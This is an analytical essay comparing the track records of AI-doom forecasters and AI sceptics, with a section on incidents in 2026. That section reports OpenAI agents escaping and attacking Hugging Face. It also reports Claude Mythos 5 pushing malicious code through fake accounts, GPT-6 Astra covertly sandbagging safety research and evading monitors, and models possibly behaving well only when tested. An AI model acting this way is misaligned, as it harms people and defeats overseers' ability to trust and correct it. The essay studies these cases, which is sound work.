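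If each of these four steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For that chance to reach 99.5%, every step must be nearly 99.9% likely. Yudkowsky warns that people who split a claim into stages tend to underestimate its probability, because they forget that each stage becomes likelier once the earlier ones have happened. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't justify putting every step at nearly 99.9%.

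Reviewers mostly attacked the steps in the argument. Kraus (2025) makes this complaint in the title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book more accessible than the pair's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that they never fully explain. One dispute in the comments on that review was about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Vaniver points out there that the book treats interpretability researchers as heroes. The book claims only that seeing an AI's bad intentions doesn't tell you how to build one without them.

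Shariatmadari notes that many prophecies of doom have failed, but that a person can be a "serial doom-monger, and still be right". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* likewise treats the truth of the book's claim as the only thing that matters about it. Both are correct, but neither helps a reader who can't judge the claim directly.

The criticism most relevant to Yudkowsky's record comes from Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work. Its essay, which a LessWrong user reposted with comments as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, calls the case for AI doom unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation would count against it. Mechanize has an obvious interest in saying so, but readers can test the charge against events.

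By October 2026, Soares had not paid into his pension for a decade and thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. His decision not to pay into a pension is good evidence that he, at least, believes what he writes, but almost no evidence that he is right.

### The incidents of 2026

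In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the year since the book came out. Their main evidence is the escape of OpenAI's agents, which began inside the company in May, reached the internet and led to the attack on Hugging Face in July. They describe swarms of agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the others.

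Independent investigators found much the same. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures are estimates because the investigators used AI to help read the records, and it repeatedly left out evidence and overstated the certainty of its findings.

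The episode also worried people with no stake in Yudkowsky's reputation. In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026) says it made him more afraid of humans losing a conflict with machines, and that the scariest part was how the agents communicated and put one another first. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but Anthropic's own models were soon in trouble too.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created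 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed versions of the scenario to test whether the model had the excuse of thinking everything was part of the simulation. The model did often reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less of it.

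Newer Claude models attacked less in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Better training may have made the models behave, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. The second possibility is close to what Yudkowsky has long feared, because good behaviour in a test would then reveal little about behaviour outside one.

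In November 2026, OpenAI described a subtler failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. On matched programming tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work looked like AI capabilities research, and about 10% when it looked like safety research. The model did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model showed almost no gap. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

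An AI secretly sabotaging safety research matches Yudkowsky's essays more in outline than in detail. The drop went along with the model's ethical doubts, and many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, could trouble a person too. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The model seems to have had scruples and hidden them, which is alarming but is not the indifference to human values that Yudkowsky expects.

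Other results from the same year went against him. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that they had trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act, and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits. So a model can learn something general about ethics if developers teach it in the right way.

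The extent of this is uncertain. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

After finding that its models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly of tests and training. It found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as bad, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is only partly reassuring about how common serious misconduct is, because in most of the transcripts the model had no chance to attack anyone, Claude itself did the second stage of the search, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

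### Which theory saw this coming?

Duncan Sabien, who worked on the one-year review, thinks events are proving MIRI right. Sabien cites emergent drives, deception, hacking and "brittle proxies", meaning goals that match what people want only under familiar conditions. MIRI warned about all of these years ago. But Yudkowsky deserves more credit than his rivals for a prediction only to the extent that they didn't make it too.

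In *How prescient was the early AI safety community*, Muehlhauser (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to compare several texts from before 2015 with what had happened by the summer of 2026. Claude judged that a 2006 paper by Yudkowsky and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were both mostly right about the general form of the problem but mostly wrong about the form the technology would take. It also found that AI systems now show some of the drives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008. It called Yudkowsky both the "most wrong and the most prescient" person in a 2013 conversation that included Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei. Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, did not check these assessments, so they deserve about as much weight as a quick opinion from a well-read stranger. But they match what Garfinkel and the events of 2026 suggest.

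| What happened | Did Yudkowsky's theory predict it? | Who else expected something similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Vast computing power and data drove progress | No | Hanson, in broad terms |
| AI systems cheat on tasks when the scoring allows it | Yes | Most machine learning researchers |
| They seek access and resources that nobody gave them | Yes | Omohundro, Bostrom, Christiano |
| They do things that they can describe as harmful | Yes | Most AI-risk specialists |
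| Serious misbehaviour appears while people can still stop it | Not clearly | Christiano and others who expect gradual progress |
| Some ethical training carries over to new situations | No, or only in weaker systems | People who think alignment is ordinary engineering |

Yudkowsky does best on the fourth row. Critics of AI risk used to say that a truly intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant and so wouldn't do anything monstrous. People at MIRI answered that an AI could understand and not care. Mythos 5 provided a small example when it attacked people while agreeing that it would harm them. This counts against the critics, but it doesn't set Yudkowsky apart from other specialists who made the same point.

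To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to Yudkowsky's view that catastrophe is nearly certain, 50% to a view like Christiano's, that the danger is serious but avoidable, and 40% to the view that AI will be easy to control. Suppose also that incidents like those of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening under the first view, 70% under the second and 20% under the third. After the incidents, the reader should give the three views about 17%, 67% and 15%. The view that AI will be easy to control becomes much less likely, but most of the probability it loses goes to the view like Christiano's rather than to Yudkowsky's.

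If Anthropic's results from May had a 30% chance of occurring under Yudkowsky's view, 60% under Christiano's and 80% under the third, adding them changes the probabilities of the three views to roughly 9%, 70% and 21%. Yudkowsky's view ends up about as probable as it was at the start, though the reader is now considerably more worried.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the second step. They hold that good behaviour in systems people can still control says little about a superintelligence that no one could control. If they are right, Anthropic's training results are not reassuring, but the break-ins at Hugging Face are hardly evidence for their theory either, because the agents that carried them out were not superintelligent. Anyone who counts the break-ins as evidence for the theory should also count the training results against it.

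## The record of outsiders who doubt AI

In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. The programs of the time followed explicit rules for handling symbols, and Dreyfus argued that this approach would stall. He expanded this argument in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He had no background in AI and ridiculed its researchers.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known predictions and found that Dreyfus did far better than the founders of the field. In 1955 the founders proposed a summer conference at Dartmouth College, where they hoped to make major progress on language, abstraction and creativity. They were experienced and had a careful plan, and Armstrong and colleagues think a neutral observer would have considered theirs the most reliable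 forecast available. But every task they listed turned out to be much harder than they expected.

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus noticed a pattern in AI projects. An early success led to grand claims, and then unexpected difficulties brought disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way.

Dreyfus also explained that people use context to work out what an ambiguous sentence means and recognise objects through unconscious processes, so programmers struggled to write rules for either. Armstrong and colleagues stress that he was often right for the right reasons, which makes him a correct contrarian as this report uses the term.

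Dreyfus's main mistake was to push his argument too far. He suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits, and that intelligent machines would need some other kind of hardware. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, produce understandable translations and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Researchers had found new methods that avoided many of the problems he described. Modern neural networks learn from examples, so programmers don't have to write the rules that Dreyfus thought were impossible to write. A good objection to one method may not apply to the next, and this could also prove true of arguments that language models are a dead end.

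Dreyfus is still the best example of a correct outsider in AI's history, because he contradicted the experts on their own subject and events supported much of his reasoning. But a reader in 1965 would have had trouble recognising this. The only good signs Armstrong and colleagues found at the time were that he knew a lot about current AI work and that many of his claims were testable. They think it would have been reasonable to find him implausible, and they warn that most predictions by outsiders are wrong. They say researchers in 1965 should have allowed that he might be partly right, and watched whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment continued.

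### Grading Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster who also runs a public relations firm, argues that AI is a bubble and that the technology has stopped improving. Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked Zitron's predictions after seeing people cite him more than any other AI sceptic. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu (2026) concludes that Zitron was wrong about roughly everything that could be scored.

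Luu had graded famous futurists in 2022 by reading whole books and stopping when the author became repetitive. Zitron repeats himself so much that this method would have produced only a few predictions. Luu instead asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying successes or failures, then read or skimmed the linked posts and dropped some predictions that ChatGPT had misread. Luu scored only predictions with known outcomes, and left out any that were untestable or almost certain to come true.

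Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. His critics often misreport this as a failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu counts it as neither a failure nor a success, because a company that loses money must always either collapse or raise more.

Luu works through one example in detail. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Their revenues since then, from Luu's figures, are:

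| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | 17% | 18% |

Operating profits also grew by 15% to 21% at all three companies in 2025. These figures refute Zitron's claim that the companies had run out of ways to grow, which was his explanation for their interest in AI. They don't prove that Meta will keep thriving or that its spending on AI will pay off.

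His evidence was weak even in 2024. For Meta, he relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, although most other estimates and the company's own figures contradicted it. For Google, he blamed one executive for damaging its search engine. Even if he was right, Google could still have grown through YouTube and its cloud business.

Zitron also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job. Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. Luu points out that this prediction also contradicted the earlier one, since a company desperate enough to put AI into everything could easily have reached 500 million. Zitron also suspected something odd about Anthropic's reported revenue because his own total was lower. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that the discrepancy came from date errors in Zitron's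 spreadsheet, which left out ten days in February, counted ten days in March twice and treated two months in autumn as one.

Luu's grading has weaknesses. A chatbot chose the sample and one person scored it. Luu also has no patience with Zitron and expects the post to contain several errors. Different graders can reach very different results. Luu says the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% of a set of predictions right, while Kurzweil claimed 86%. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and found the predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate. Even so, a more generous grader could not mark Zitron's predictions about Gemini or the companies' growth as correct.

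Zitron has often been wrong, but he may still be right next time. If he would predict an AI company's collapse whether or not it was in trouble, his prediction is not evidence that the company is in trouble or that it is safe. Luu adds that even if OpenAI and Anthropic went bankrupt, existing models would still change a good deal of work.

### Doubters from neighbouring fields

Many people who doubt AI have more relevant training than Zitron. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, expects AI to raise productivity only modestly. That forecast is within his own field, but nobody can fairly call it a success or a failure yet, because the period it covers won't end for years and national statistics don't separate AI's effect on productivity from other influences.

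Other data show why a modest forecast is reasonable even when AI spreads quickly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it rarely. A study estimated that it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite these figures in *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that powerful technologies take decades to spread through an economy.

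*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind AI 2027, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only minutes a week on Amazon. It also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions. Hospitals are slow to buy AI systems for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. This shows that AI can spread without an institution's approval, but not that it has made hospitals much more productive.

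Acemoglu has also argued that people should worry about the harm AI is doing now rather than about superintelligence. Scott Alexander compared this to saying that climate change already causes hurricanes, so nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader objects that climate change in 2100 will be the same process as today's, only further along, whereas today's AI may never lead to superintelligence. The reader is right that the comparison assumes the point in dispute. But Acemoglu's argument is also incomplete, because present harms are no evidence against future ones, and an economist's knowledge of wages and productivity doesn't supply that evidence.

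Psychologists and cognitive scientists have made claims that are easier to check. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that language models failed to count the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. According to *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist in the same debate, guessed that larger models would not solve the problem, but the next major version did. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander traces this kind of doubt in Pinker's writing back to 2019.

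Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the examples, so they aren't a complete record. In each one, a doubter finds something that current AI can't do and treats it as a lasting limit. A list of current failures is useful, but the doubter also needs to explain why more data, more computing power or better methods won't fix them. Dreyfus did explain this, but even he was right only about the methods of his time.

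By autumn 2026, AI had gone from miscounting trophies to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous case. Alexander mentions another, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which an unreleased OpenAI model solved. These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already written. They are weaker evidence about work such as running a hospital, where nobody can check every step by computer.

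Two recent descriptions of AI progress also don't fit what happened in the months after they were published. Salvaggio (October 2025) wrote in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that apparent improvements in AI were often design tricks that made a product seem more reliable, and that people mistook more fluent sentences for thought. In January 2026, Zitron said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

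### Pinker's case against AI doom

Pinker's fullest attack on predictions of human extinction came out of a quarrel with Alexander, who had helped write AI 2027. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such events reward clever insults and oversimplify the question. He accepted that AI has real dangers but called most extinction scenarios preposterous. Alexander answered in October with the open letter that lists Pinker's mistakes.

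In November, Pinker replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opens with one ending of AI 2027, in which an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then decides that people are in its way and kills nearly everyone with hidden biological weapons. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker has been developing his case against such forecasts since 2018.

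Pinker's most important argument is about what intelligence is. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull people to clever people, and then to machines that know everything. In the letter, he describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Even a very clever AI could not deduce from first principles how a new virus would behave in millions of human bodies. It would need to run tests, which take time and which somebody might notice.

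Pinker also denies that greater intelligence brings a desire for power. He argues that people evolved to compete for status, but engineers build machines for other purposes. And an AI depends on people for chips and electricity. In the satirical review *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker sees this dependence as protection against an apocalypse, alongside ordinary safeguards such as making companies pay for harm.

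According to Robbins, Pinker dismisses estimates like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, similarly complains that people who can't keep track of all the considerations make up a number. In an example from the specialists' own writing, Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be reasonable, and also that he thinks the risk is more than 50%. The two statements may cover different periods, but a reader can't tell how he got from one to the other.

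Finally, Pinker distrusts the way people reach these conclusions. In a statement in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he says they build long chains of abstract reasoning on doubtful assumptions and ignore what they could learn from psychology, evolutionary biology and the history of technology. The economist Tyler Cowen, who published the statement, found Pinker harsh but mostly agreed. Past predictions of doom add to the suspicion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), John Mueller quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving unavoidably towards a nuclear world war.

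Together, these points make a serious argument. Someone can accept that AI will become extremely good at mathematics and programming and still doubt that it would want to kill everyone, could learn how without experiments, or could survive without the people who maintain its machines.

### The replies

Alexander answered the argument about intelligence in his October letter, before the long essay appeared. He says he doesn't need a theory of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has given a good reason why it should level off just below human ability. He adds that newer models have improved at translating, writing poetry and forecasting politics together, often without specific training in each,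 which would be surprising if these abilities had little in common.

AI Futures Project makes the same point with a joke from a 2017 paper that Garfinkel co-wrote before he criticised Yudkowsky's record. The paper applies the usual objections to superintelligence to size, and "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Like intelligence, size has no single definition, since a long, thin snake is bigger than a person in one sense and smaller in another. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person, just as Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, whichever definition one prefers.

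These replies deal well with the claim that "more intelligent than humans" is meaningless, but less well with Pinker's point about experiments. AI Futures Project says future systems may need less data. A teenager learns to drive in months, whereas driverless cars took about two decades, so machines may not always learn so slowly. But a system that learns quickly from each experiment still has to do some experiments. The major mathematical proofs of 2026 don't help to settle this, because mathematics is the subject in which thought alone can achieve most.

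Pinker's argument about the desire for power looks weaker after 2026. Specialists expect AI to seek power because of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a desire to dominate. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face even though nobody had built them to be ambitious. This shows that machines can seek power without a human-like motive, though it doesn't show that a future system would kill people.

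AI's dependence on chips and electricity protects people only as long as they control both. Alexander expects people to hand over that control voluntarily. AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive users will determine how fast this happens, and points to contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies. Pinker is still right that an AI that destroyed its power supply would destroy itself. This is strong evidence against a takeover in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence against one after robots run the factories.

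Pinker's complaint about invented numbers also applies to his own position. Calling a scenario preposterous implies a very low probability, and that judgement is based on no better data than Alexander's. Refusing to give a number also doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) answers an earlier version of Pinker's argument by saying that past failed prophecies can't rule out every new worry. Pinker had also argued that worrying about AI wastes resources and that a constant "drumbeat of doom" makes people give up. The paper replies that worrying would be a waste only if the risk were not serious, which is the point in dispute.

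Pinker and Alexander disagree less about policy than their tone suggests. Robbins points out that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree mainly about whether extinction is a realistic enough possibility to shape regulation.

### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to say what a doubter can still reasonably believe after the events of 2026. He starts with what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which consists of three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards.

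Williams separates the direction of each prediction from its speed and scale. A person can agree that AI will increasingly help to build better AI but expect this to take decades, or expect the resulting systems to be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. He calls this position responsible scepticism and broadly shares it. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities that it has or will clearly have soon, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human minds contain something no machine could copy.

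One of his reasons for doubt is that changes this large and fast are extremely rare, so a reader should start by assigning them a low probability. But he admits that no argument he knows is decisive. He thinks the best ones show at most that the superintelligence perspective is wrong about speed and scale. Responsible sceptics should therefore accept that that perspective might be true, and governments should take that possibility into account.

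Two people who agree that AI is improving could still disagree tenfold about the length of the software tasks it will be able to complete in two years. According to Williams, the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 11, while doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by about 116.

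Williams's distinction can also make it too easy to give people credit. Luu found that futurists defend failed forecasts by saying that part of what they predicted did happen, though it took two to twenty times as long as they forecast. If someone predicts superintelligence in 2027 and it arrives in 2060, they will have been right about the direction, but anyone who planned around 2027 will have planned badly. Dates matter a great deal to a government choosing between emergency controls and slow reform.

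It is also unclear who meets Williams's standard for responsible scepticism. He counts Pinker as a responsible sceptic, and Pinker's present argument may deserve the label. But in 2022 and 2023 Pinker made the kind of guesses about AI's limits that a responsible sceptic is supposed to avoid.

### Does a mistake about abilities matter for catastrophe?

Suppose Clara and David both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.4%. Clara thinks there is only a 2% chance that anyone will build very powerful AI by then, but a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. David thinks very powerful AI is 80% likely by then, with a 0.5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe.

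Then AI progresses much faster than Clara expected, and both now think powerful AI is 90% likely. Clara should raise her estimate of catastrophe from 0.4% to 18%, while David should raise his only to 0.45%. The same news can affect two people with the same opinion about the danger very differently if they held that opinion for different reasons.

It helps to know why someone doubts the danger of AI. Zitron dismisses it almost entirely because he thinks AI won't get better, so his failed predictions remove most of his reasons. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, relies on a similar claim. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence. Nobody has yet proved him wrong, but if he is wrong, his reassurance no longer holds either.

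Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, is harder to classify. He accepts that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks, but rejects the claim that it could cause human extinction within five years. He also defends Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, against personal attacks. He thinks Coxon could say with authority what people inside the companies believe, but that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus's own claims can be divided in the same way, since his knowledge of how language models fail is more useful than his forecasts of how soon those failures will end.

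Pinker falls between Clara and David. His points about motives and electricity don't depend on AI being weak. But he used the idea that intelligence is a set of separate mechanisms to doubt both that AI would improve and that it could be catastrophic. That idea led him to the wrong conclusion about improvement, so it deserves less trust as a reason to doubt catastrophe.

The same rule applies to people on the other side. Yudkowsky's mistakes about nanotechnology and small teams count heavily against arguments that depend on a sudden leap by one group, but much less against the argument that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals. Luu similarly points out that listing enthusiasts who were also wrong, as some of Zitron's defenders do, doesn't make Zitron's predictions any more accurate.

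### What sceptics add when they are wrong

Salvaggio's description of AI's abilities has aged badly, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks that when people describe AI as a few years from superhuman ability, officials and companies trust today's systems with decisions those systems can't make reliably. He also thinks talk of scheming machines can hide the people responsible. He points to the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car whose safety problems led to new laws. Regulators looked at what the company had chosen to build, and he wants them to do the same with AI.

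Sceptics can notice such problems because they focus on different things. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that breached a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. He sees an ordinary security failure and thinks the companies' fixation on a future "machine god" makes such failures worse. Many AI-risk specialists would see the same breach as an early sign of what they fear, but a company can fix the portal without deciding which explanation is right.

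There is also a statistical reason to listen to people who are less accurate than the specialists. When the two groups' estimates are averaged, their errors partly cancel out. Suppose the specialists' shared estimate is typically off by 10 points and a sceptic's by 15, for unrelated reasons. An average that gives the specialists 69% of the weight and the sceptic 31% will typically be off by about 8.3 points. A sceptic who says the same thing whatever happens doesn't improve the average in this way.

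Mistaken sceptics can do harm too, especially if they have large audiences. After Luu published the grading, a fair number of people wrote in to insist that AI models had not improved since 2023 or 2024. Anyone who believes this will be badly prepared for changes at work or AI attacks on their computer systems, whatever the chance of extinction.

However, discouraging doubt can hide disagreement. Salvaggio writes that people who raise sceptical points at AI policy meetings usually apologise and insist that they are not really sceptics. If that is common, people at these meetings seem to agree partly out of politeness, and an outsider will overestimate how many of them do.
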